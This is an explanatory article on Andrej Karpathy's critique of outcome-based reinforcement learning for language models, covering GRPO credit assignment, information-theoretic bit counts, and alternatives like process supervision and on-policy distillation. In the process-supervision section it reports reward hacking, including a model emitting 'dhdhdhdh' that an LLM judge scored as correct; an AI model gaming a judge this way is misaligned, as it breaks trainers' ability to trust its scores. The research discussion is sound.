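# Karpathy's "sucking supervision through a straw" critique of outcome-based reinforcement learning

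## Karpathy's argument and the training method it attacks

"Sucking supervision through a straw" is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of how large language models learn from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training that produced today's reasoning models. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, used the phrase on the Dwarkesh Podcast of 17 October 2025. A model may work on a problem for a minute or longer and write thousands of words of reasoning, but training uses only a single number that records whether the final answer was right. If it was right, training makes everything the model wrote a little more likely in future, and if it was wrong, a little less likely. Karpathy called this "stupid and crazy". *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the interview sent shockwaves through the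 tech world.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Karpathy about a woman who starts a business and finds out only after ten years whether it has succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, but surely not by becoming slightly more or less likely to repeat everything she did. Patel wanted to know the equivalent in machine learning. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy answers that there isn't one yet, that reinforcement learning is "terrible", and that everything the field had before it was much worse.

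### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable, so every token supplies a correction. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that researchers kept this objective fixed from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond while they scaled up the models and the data, and that labs began to choose and arrange the text more carefully from about 2023.

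A pretrained model can only continue text. To turn it into an assistant, labs fine-tune it by imitation. People write good conversations or worked solutions, and the model trains on them token by token, as it did in pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed that a little of this training made an autocomplete system conversational while keeping its knowledge intact, a result Karpathy told Patel was surprising at the time. The drawback is that somebody has to write the solutions, and the model learns to do what that person did.

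Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs only tasks whose results a program can check, not written solutions. AI Engineer, a conference series, describes one widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as a four-step loop: give the model a prompt, sample several completions, score them, and update the model to favour the ones that scored higher. Each completion, called a rollout, is one full attempt from the prompt to the final answer. For a maths problem the score is typically 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

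The program then subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. The difference is the rollout's advantage, and it sets the size and direction of the change to the model's weights. In its simplest form the update, which researchers call a policy gradient, is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}\right), \qquad A_i = r_i-\bar r$$

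Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the task, *N* for the number of rollouts and *T<sub>i</sub>* for the length of rollout *i* in tokens. *y<sub>i,t</sub>* is token *t* of rollout *i*, and *π* is the probability the model gave that token, given everything before it. The gradient of log *π* is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable. The advantage, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the rollout's score *r<sub>i</sub>* minus the average score. The update makes the token more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

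*A* has a subscript for the rollout but none for the token, and this is what Karpathy objects to. Token 12 may have been the key insight and token 900 a slip in arithmetic, but the program multiplies both by the same *A*. The formula also covers imitation. With human-written text in place of the rollouts and every *A* set to 1, it becomes ordinary fine-tuning. Working versions of GRPO add refinements, such as a limit on how far one update can move the model, but they still use one *A* for the whole rollout.

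The order of the stages matters because the model learns nothing if no rollout succeeds. Every score then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Karpathy ran into this early at OpenAI on Universe, a project to build an agent that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An untrained network pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so the project used up computing power without making progress. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model that already succeeds some of the time. The method Karpathy was attacking does work, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models with OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, and with dramatic gains in hard mathematics and software engineering.

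### Too little signal, and in the wrong places

The straw image joins two complaints that are worth pulling apart, because they have different remedies.

One is scarcity. In a separate essay on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, Patel sets a signal on every token in pretraining against a single reward after a chain of reasoning tens of thousands of tokens long. The disproportion grows with the task. An agent that spends three hours repairing a piece of software may also get one pass or fail at the end, for far more work. (How much information that one result carries, in bits, depends on how often the model succeeds.)

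The other problem is noise. The method applies what little supervision it gets to the wrong tokens as well as the right ones, because it can't identify which steps of a rollout caused its success. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Karpathy says specialists would describe the estimator as having high variance, but he prefers to call it noisy.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, feedback is still scarce because the model gets only one score, but the credit isn't misplaced because only one token could have earned it. With long rollouts, a lab can reduce the noise from misplaced credit by sampling more of them and averaging, though halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. Averaging doesn't fix the scarcity, since each rollout still yields only one number.

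### A hundred attempts at one problem

Karpathy's example is a maths problem that the model attempts 100 times in parallel, reaching the right answer in three. He says training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Working through the arithmetic confirms part of this account and corrects part of it.

The average score is 0.03, so each success has an advantage of +0.97 and each failure has an advantage of −0.03, applied equally to every token in the rollout. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes these values to roughly +5.7 and −0.18 but keeps their ratio the same.) The failures also affect training, since there are 97 of them and their combined negative advantage equals the combined positive advantage of the successes in size.

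Now suppose that 40 of the 100 rollouts open with the same wrong turn. One of the 40 recovers and gets the right answer, and the other two successes come from the 60 rollouts that avoided the wrong turn. In the rollout that recovered, the update reinforces the wrong turn at full strength, +0.97, as Karpathy complains. In the other 39, it discourages the wrong turn by 0.03 each, or 1.17 in all. The total is −0.20 for the 40 rollouts that took the wrong turn and +0.20 for the 60 that avoided it, so on balance the model becomes less likely to take it.

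Karpathy's wording is accurate about a single rollout but too strong about the batch. A step that lowers the chance of success will become rarer on average over many batches, even though the procedure never identifies it as a mistake. But because the method learns only from differences between attempts, the credit and blame for a bad habit that appears in all 100 rollouts add up to exactly zero.

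"On average" is also carrying a lot of weight. One success in 40 against two in 60 is a difference that chance could easily produce. Suppose the opening made no difference at all, and the three successes simply fell at random among the 100 rollouts. The total push on the opening would then depend on how many of the three happened to land among the 40:

| Successes among the 40 | Total push on the opening | Probability |
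|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | 21% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 44% |
| 2 | +0.80 | 29% |
| 3 | +1.80 | 6% |

The example's result of one success is the most likely outcome even when the "wrong turn" is harmless. If the wrong turn actually cuts the success rate from 3.3% to 2.5%, about 35% of new batches of this size and mix will still reinforce it. The direction of the update is right on average but unreliable for any single batch, which is roughly what "high variance" means.

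The problem is worse with smaller groups. With 16 rollouts and the same 3% pass rate (the share of rollouts that succeed), about 61% of groups contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. In most of the rest, a single successful rollout provides all the positive reinforcement. A commenter on Patel's essay points out that at low pass rates, the update from a batch depends heavily on whether it happened to include a correct rollout. Easier problems are less affected.

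A rollout that goes down a wrong alley and still reaches the right answer must also contain the step where the model corrected the error, and the update reinforces that step too. Whether reinforcing both does more harm than good depends on what one wants the model to learn. A habit of checking and backtracking is useful on almost any problem, while this particular wrong alley may never come up again. Karpathy's example leaves out the benefit of reinforcing that habit.

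### How people learn instead

Karpathy contrasted this training with how a person solves a problem. A person wouldn't make hundreds of attempts, he told Patel, and after finding the solution would review which parts of the work went well and which didn't. In terms of the formula, this amounts to giving each step its own advantage, with reasons. Karpathy said that current language models had no equivalent, though he had seen papers attempting one, including one from Google the day before, and he thought the need was obvious to everyone in the field. The natural fix is to score the intermediate steps, perhaps with another language model as judge, but Karpathy considered this hard to get right.

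Karpathy went further and doubted that people use reinforcement learning much outside motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He argues that treating people as reinforcement learners on intellectual tasks seems to predict their behaviour better, even if they are smarter about it than the pure algorithm and choose much of their own training material. Both views rest on observation and intuition, not experiments. The critique doesn't depend on who is right, because if a better way of assigning credit exists, spreading one score evenly over ten thousand tokens is wasteful however people learn.

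Karpathy also acknowledged that reinforcement learning has advantages over imitation. It needs only a way to check the answer, rather than an expert to copy, so the model can improve its scores by itself and even discover solutions that no human would have come up with. Karpathy called that incredible, but in the next sentence he called the method stupid. He predicted that training would need several more major changes to its algorithms, "three or four or five more".

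### Before and after the interview

Karpathy had raised the idea three months earlier, in a post on X on 13 July 2025. He objected to doing a long stretch of work only to learn "a single scalar outcome" (one number) at the end.

In another post from the same year, Karpathy called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, as The Decoder reported in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. This is a different complaint, about whether the reward is correct. A perfect answer key would resolve it but leave the straw just as narrow. His emphasis seems to have shifted over time. In August 2024, according to the same report, he dismissed training on human preferences as a "vibe check" and thought reinforcement learning could be a breakthrough if it had objective rewards. Maths and code now supply such rewards, and the straw complaint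 applies fully to them.

Despite the bearish post, Karpathy still rated reinforcement learning a step up from imitation, expected its use to "continue to grow substantially", and saw promise in interactive environments, digital spaces where a model acts and observes the results. These views are compatible because an environment is a source of feedback, and outcome-based reinforcement learning is one way to use it. A coding agent can react to each error message as it works, but outcome-based training updates its weights using only the final score. One alternative Karpathy mentioned was "system prompt learning", in which a model would keep lessons as text in its context instead of changing its weights.

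Karpathy followed the interview with a clarification on X, which Willison (2025) links to in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Karpathy called his forecasts five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with the sceptics. By December he was giving reinforcement learning considerable credit. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) excerpted, he wrote that training on automatically checkable rewards had become the major new stage of model building in 2025, and that models trained this way had learned on their own to go back and forth until they had an answer and to break a problem into intermediate steps, which nobody had scored individually.

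## How much a model can learn from one final score

Others had estimated how much information a final score supplies before Karpathy compared the process to a straw. *LoRA Without Regret*, published on 29 September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimated that each rollout's score supplies about one bit, the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. The philosopher Toby Ord arrived at the same figure in his essay on inefficiency, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative posted on 9 October, eight days before the interview, and compared it with what pretraining supplies. Patel's essay came after the interview.

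### Counting the bits

Ord starts with GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Identifying one of them with no other knowledge takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is cuts that to about 11. Well into pretraining, a model can predict so much from the preceding text that each new token adds only about 3 bits.

For reinforcement learning, Ord looks at the length of a rollout. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American maths competition, and a later version used about 23,000. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, a pass/fail result supplies at most 1 bit, while pretraining text of the same length supplies about 30,000 bits. Ord guesses that a rollout runs to a million tokens for agent tasks that would take a person an hour or two. The result would still supply at most 1 bit, compared with about 3 million bits from the same length of pretraining text.

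The figure of 3 bits per token is uncertain. Ord checks it by dividing GPT-4's storage by its number of training tokens, but this assumes each weight holds about 30 bits. Thinking Machines cites experiments on synthetic data in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 kept roughly 0.2 bits per training token, a fifteenth of the original figure. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens would still provide about 2,000 bits, compared with 1 bit from the final score of a 10,000-token rollout.

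One bit is also the best case. How much a result tells the learner depends on how surprising it is, and the average over passes and failures is the entropy of the pass rate *p*:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail score carries exactly 1 bit of information on average when the pass rate is 50%. When the pass rate is 3%, a success carries about 5 bits because it is rare, but the far more common failure carries only 0.04, so the average is 0.19 bits. At that pass rate, the scores for the 100 rollouts in Karpathy's example carry about 19 bits in total. At 10,000 tokens each, the rollouts take a million tokens to generate, and a million tokens of pretraining text would supply about 3 million bits.

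Patel's essay separates the two causes of the shortfall:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}}=\frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}}\times\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for measuring computation. Long rollouts shrink the first factor, which people had already been discussing. Patel isolates the second by imagining a one-token answer. In pretraining, the model sees the correct token and gains −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it had given that token. In reinforcement learning, it guesses a token and learns only whether the guess was right.

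| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass/fail result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (random guess among 100,000 tokens) | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 3% | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

On average, pass/fail feedback never gives a model more information than seeing the correct answer does. As readers of the essay pointed out, this holds even when the model is usually right. The last row seems to show reinforcement learning ahead in that case because the middle column gives the gain when one particular answer turns out to be correct, while the right-hand column averages over success and failure. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average, while guessing and hearing right or wrong provides 0.91. With only two possible answers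 the methods tie, because hearing that one is wrong reveals the other.

Patel then assumes that every tenfold rise in pass rate takes the same amount of compute, which would put almost all of training in the top rows of the table. Readers disputed this too, because scaling laws describe prediction error, not pass rates, and going from 90% to 99% may take as much compute as reaching 90%. Their objection affects the estimate of how long a model spends at a low pass rate, but a model at that stage still learns almost nothing from a pass/fail result.

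### Why these figures are ceilings

Schulman gives a short proof that the limit is real for the kind of training Karpathy attacked. In the update rule, only the advantage *A* depends on whether the rollout succeeded. The gradient that *A* multiplies, *S*, is the same either way. Whatever the update *G* reveals about the unknown reward function *R* must therefore come through *A*. With *h* for the current model and its training history,

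$$I(G;R\mid h)\;\le\;I(A;R\mid S,h)\;\le\;H(A)$$

where *I* is the information one quantity carries about another. The update may change billions of weights, but multiplying a long list of numbers by one score doesn't add information about the goal. Making the model larger doesn't help either.

The total amount of information is small. Schulman's team trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, which could provide at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, used 5.3 million rollouts, for a maximum of about 660 kilobytes. A small number of weights should be able to store so little information. The team tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Even at the smallest standard size, about 3 million weights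 on an 8-billion-parameter model, LoRA did as well on maths as training the whole model. In imitation learning on larger datasets, small sets of added weights ran out of capacity.

None of this measures what a model learns, which may be far less than the ceiling. The proof also covers only policy gradient methods. Thinking Machines notes that a model could learn more from each rollout if the algorithm also trained it to predict its environment.

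A lab has some control over how much information each result provides, up to the ceiling. Moving from problems with a 3% pass rate to problems with a 50% pass rate gives five times as much information per result. A stronger base model has the same effect by raising the pass rate on the lab's existing problems. Self-play in games such as Go keeps the win rate near 50% automatically, since the opponents are equally strong. The evidence for curricula on language models is less clear. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Bauer and colleagues got up to five times the sample efficiency from problems of mixed difficulty as from easy ones alone. In Chaudhry's own runs on a similar counting task, mixing gained 4.4 points, which was too close to the variation between runs to be conclusive.

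Ord points out that many practical uses need a model that succeeds more than 99% of the time, and at that level each result again provides less than 0.08 bits of information. Partial credit helps a little. A score for how many of ten software tests passed has eleven possible values, so it provides at most 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score.

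### The reply: few bits, but about the right thing

The AI researcher Beren Millidge at first accepted Ord's reasoning and was puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working, then published an explanation in July 2026. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It sometimes produces strong gains in ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step, so ten steps deliver at most 640 bytes of information.

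Millidge answers that the two methods provide information about different things. Most of the information in the text of a worked maths solution concerns matters such as whether the writer put "so" or "therefore", and pretraining pushes the model to predict all of it. Some information in text is unpredictable in principle, such as the end of Patel's example sentence, "Bob's favorite color is". The pass/fail result is only one bit, but it concerns what the trainer wants the model to do. Millidge describes this as a difference in signal-to-noise ratio. Pretraining text also contains the information that would improve the model at the task, but the gradients from everything else drown it out.

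*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) had given much the same account five months earlier. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths by changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which controlled the mix of fixed random adjustments to the model's layers. The model's average over six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so changing 13 numbers achieved two-thirds of that gain. On school word problems, training 13 numbers by reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while training 13 by imitating written solutions raised it to 83%.

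Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same result. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. But small updates aren't limited to maths. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed the changes from reinforcement learning by a factor of almost 15,000 on average and kept 84–97% of the performance across mathematics, programming, database queries and general-knowledge reasoning.

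Millidge's other piece of evidence is less secure. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts does worse in practice than reinforcement learning, even though it gives an error signal at every token. Millidge argues that it should do much better if bits per token were what mattered.

Chaudhry ran that comparison on a small Qwen model, using counting problems with a single whole-number answer. Both methods used the same problems and number of rollouts. Fine-tuning trained token by token on only the correct rollouts, which is the same as setting the advantage in the update rule to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On problems of mixed difficulty, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 78.8% with reinforcement learning and to 69.6% with fine-tuning. On the hardest third of the test problems, reinforcement learning doubled accuracy from 29% to 58%, while fine-tuning barely changed it. In a single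 control run with random rewards, accuracy fell to 47.7%, so the gain depended on the information in the score.

Fine-tuning may have done poorly for more ordinary reasons than noise. It ignored the failures, and only 595 of the 7,961 rollouts it kept came from hard problems, because a model mostly succeeds on easy ones. Fresh rollouts also matter. Chaudhry recovered about 30% of the gap on one set of problems by repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a similar method competitive with GRPO, and traced GRPO's main advantage to its discarding problems on which every rollout failed.

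Even a large gap wouldn't count against Ord in the way Millidge supposes. The model wrote those successful rollouts itself, so their text contains no outside information about the task. The only new information is that the checker passed them, which is at most one bit, the same as reinforcement learning gets. Counting bits correctly therefore predicts no advantage for fine-tuning a model on its own successes. Millidge's account has a stronger case when the text comes from someone else, as in the 13-number experiment.

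A commenter on one of Ord's essays raised a simpler objection. By the information count, perhaps a millionth of the information in the weights of OpenAI's o3 came from reinforcement learning, yet o3 improved on GPT-4o by clearly much more than a millionth. Some of that improvement comes from letting o3 think for longer, but the commenter expected a noticeable difference even at equal thinking time. Some bits of information improve a model's ability more than others. Ord had allowed for this in the original essay, noting that it is nearly always useful to know whether a task succeeded but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

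The count also explains less about scaling than Ord first hoped. In a follow-up essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated that compute for reinforcement learning must grow about a millionfold to match the gains that a hundredfold increase in pretraining used to bring, and connected this to the shortage of information. A reader replied that a fixed handicap, however large, only delays progress, and that the handicap has to grow during training to make returns diminish faster. Rollouts do get longer, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during R1's training, and Ord worked out that with growth like this, a hundred times the compute would allow only ten times as many steps. This accounts for some of the poor scaling but, as Ord agreed, not all of it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data behind Ord's estimate as thin.

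### What neither side disputes

Millidge accepts the bit count and its main consequence, which is that reinforcement learning can teach a model a task when the base model needs only a few more bits of information to do it, but can't teach it a language from scratch. For the same reason, labs add "mid-training" before reinforcement learning, training the model on large amounts of text that resembles the behaviour they want.

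Chaudhry's results show how short that distance can be. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, and the models trained by reinforcement learning solved about 96%. Training made the model reliably reach solutions on the first try, but didn't add new ones. Picking out a solution that a model already produces once in 64 attempts takes only 6 bits of information.

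The final score provides almost no signal when a model fails nearly every attempt. *RLVP* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, almost none of which it solved. With only the final result to learn from, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt at both the start and end of training.

### Ord's prediction of narrowness

To explain how reinforcement learning succeeds so well while conveying so little information, Ord suggested that it produces narrower skills. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at one Atari game after another, but training on one game usually interfered with learning the next. Pretraining text covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expected reinforcement learning to make models very good at the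 tasks labs train them on, but to produce fewer unexpected abilities at other tasks.

Millidge expects the same unevenness for a different reason. On this view, pretraining doesn't generalise far either and only seems to because its data cover so much, whereas reinforcement learning improves only the tasks it rewards. If Millidge is right, labs can broaden a model's abilities by adding more kinds of task, but if Ord is right, the shortage of bits will make that slow and expensive, increasingly so as tasks get longer.

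Experiments on transfer have had mixed results. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents improved in the environment they trained in but often got worse in others. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual puzzles and games. It found that training on a broad set of tasks helped with unseen ones, while training on a narrow set could hurt because the model learned a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which trained models only on mathematics, reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than imitation did but added little to them.

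The best evidence of broad transfer comes from *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which studies agents that use a computer's command line. Training on only two of eight kinds of task, debugging and system administration, improved performance on others, such as data processing and numerical work. The agents' working habits also changed in the untrained areas, which suggests that transfer depends on whether the tasks call for similar habits. None of these studies varied the information per rollout while keeping the tasks the same, so their results can't distinguish Ord's explanation from Millidge's.

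### Information the score leaves out

The one-bit limit applies to the score, but a rollout contains much more information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that crashes because of a division by zero. The error message includes the type of error, the line where it happened and the input that triggered it, but outcome-based training reduces all of this to a score of 0.

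Their method uses the message to judge the individual tokens of the failed attempt. It reached 48.8% on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts, so the discarded text evidently contained useful information.

Agents that call tools produce this kind of feedback all the time. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that outcome-only training gives an agent that succeeds after a string of failed tool calls the same reward as one that makes no mistakes. Counting the failed calls distinguishes the two, and it ranks the rollouts even when all of them pass or all of them fail.

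## Whether feedback on each step can do better

Patel asked Karpathy why, if everyone can see that one score for a whole attempt is a poor signal, it hasn't been replaced by process supervision, which scores the intermediate steps. Karpathy answered that process supervision is tricky to do properly. A program can check a final answer against the key, but there is no such test for how much credit a partial solution deserves.

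Labs have tried using an LLM judge, a second language model that scores partial solutions by comparing them with the correct answer. Karpathy thought this might work for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000. A judge has billions of parameters and will give wildly wrong scores to some inputs it has never seen. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, so it finds the inputs that the judge scores too high. In one run on maths problems that Karpathy recalled, the reward suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions started out fine and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge rated them as certainly correct.

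The obvious fix is to add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy expected the retrained judge to have other blind spots, and wasn't sure that repeating the fix would ever remove them all. The judge in this case graded whole solutions, so the weakness comes from using a learned judge, not from scoring steps. But scoring each step makes a learned judge harder to avoid, because steps seldom have an answer key. For a maths problem, moving to process supervision usually means replacing the answer key with a learned judge, which is much easier to fool.

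### Step labels and value functions

The best early evidence for process supervision came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman and colleagues trained reward models, which score solutions, on different kinds of feedback. Models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8% and notes that checking each step by hand took a lot of labour.

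But these reward models only picked the best of several finished solutions, and nobody trained a model to maximise their scores. A reward model can rank ordinary solutions well and still give a top score to nonsense found by a long search.

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in its work on R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons from section 4.2 of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. The first two reasons match Karpathy's point about partial credit, and his "dhdhdhdh" example is a case of reward hacking.

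Reinforcement learning has an older way to credit steps, the value function, which is a second network that predicts a half-finished attempt's chance of success. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction. The pass rate in Karpathy's example was 3%. Suppose that in one of the three successes, the predicted chance falls from 3% to 1% when the model takes a wrong approach, rises to 70% when it abandons that approach and finds the key idea, and ends at 100%. The three steps get −0.02, +0.69 and +0.30, which add up to 0.97, the rollout's advantage under outcome-based training.

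A value function redistributes the final score across the steps. It must also learn its predictions from final scores, and if those predictions are poor, the credit it assigns to each step will be poor too. GRPO does not use a value function.

Researchers can also estimate a step's chance of success directly, by finishing the solution many times from that step and counting how many endings are right. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that labelled steps this way, which removes the human labour but takes a lot of computation. Grading one ten-step solution with sixteen continuations from each step requires 160 extra rollouts.

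### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation uses a second model differently. The second model, called the teacher, doesn't rate the student's work. It supplies the probability that it would have written each token itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published later in the month of the interview, sets out the procedure:

1. The student writes a rollout, as in reinforcement learning.
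2. The teacher reads the rollout in a single pass and returns the probability it gives to each token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's to get an advantage for that token.
4. The program runs the usual policy gradient update with these advantages.

In the notation of the earlier update rule, with *π<sub>T</sub>* for the teacher,

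$$A_{i,t}=\log \pi_T\left(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}\right)-\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Each token now has its own advantage, *A*. If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gave it 8% and the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +2.3. The loss is the average of −*A* over the tokens the student generates, called the reverse KL divergence. It can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Thinking Machines therefore calls it "unhackable", meaning that a low loss always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher, though the student will still copy the teacher's mistakes.

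In one example, the student answers a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan as if it were arithmetic. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the reasoning before it.

The Qwen team at Alibaba, in a report that Thinking Machines quotes, started with a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines' own run, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps.

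For a more direct comparison, the team trained a base model by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the team estimated that this took 50 to 100 times less compute. Some of that reduction came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

However, reinforcement learning had produced this teacher, so the two stages together used more compute than reinforcement learning alone. Thinking Machines accepts this, and describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut for passing them on. The shortcut is valuable to anyone training a small model when a large one is available to teach it. A lab whose model is already the best at a task has no other model to copy, except perhaps an earlier version of its own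 that still has a skill the current one has lost. Thinking Machines tried this after training on company documents had cut a model's instruction-following score from 85% to 79%, and distilling from the original brought it back to 83%.

### The model as its own teacher

Without a separate teacher, a model can act as its own teacher if it is given extra information. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, ran one model with two prompts. The student prompt contains only the problem. The teacher prompt adds a reference solution and an instruction to understand that solution, then solve the problem afresh. The teacher only assigns probabilities to the student's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Hübotter and colleagues' method is similar, and the extra information it gives the teacher includes error messages.

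The team compared this with GRPO on three recent maths competitions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation clearly wins only on the smallest model. On the other two, its best checkpoint leads GRPO's by less than a point, and its step-100 checkpoint trails. The stronger result is that self-distillation needed far less generated text, using one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. GRPO was also trained on unhelpful problems. Within 100 steps, more than half its batches had no differences in score to learn from, which a better choice of problems might have fixed.

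The method also relies on a more powerful model, which wrote the reference solutions. The dense feedback caused a problem too, because predictions under the two prompts differed most on stylistic words. Those differences overwhelmed the signal from the mathematics until the team capped how much any one token could contribute.

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the review that Karpathy said people do after solving a problem. The model makes an attempt, sees the result, and writes two to five bullet points on what went wrong or right and what to do next time. The program places these notes before the original problem, and the model uses them to grade the tokens it produces without them. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, using about a quarter of GRPO's compute. It also fixed 31.2% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench-Lite.

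The notes contain reasons, as Karpathy wanted, but the token scores derived from them are vaguer, and the paper disclaims "precise per-step causal attribution". Karpathy had told Patel that he hadn't seen anyone show convincingly that such a method works at the scale of a frontier lab, and a result from an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't settle that.

### Rewarding the work before the first mistake

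Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, returned to step judges but used them only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution. Their method gives the steps before it, the "good prefix", half the reward of a correct answer and penalizes the rest. In a sample of 3,000 failed rollouts, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the good prefix averaged 34% of the steps.

The paper includes a theorem about how much this could help. Picture a problem as a tree of choices *H* steps deep, with very few correct paths. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy is

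$$N_{\text{final score}}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{2^H}{H},\qquad N_{\text{good prefix}}\;\lesssim\;H$$

For 20 steps, that is about 52,000 samples with outcome feedback and 20 with feedback on each step. Similarly, someone guessing a 20-digit binary code learns very little if told only "wrong", but can fix one digit at a time if told where the first error is.

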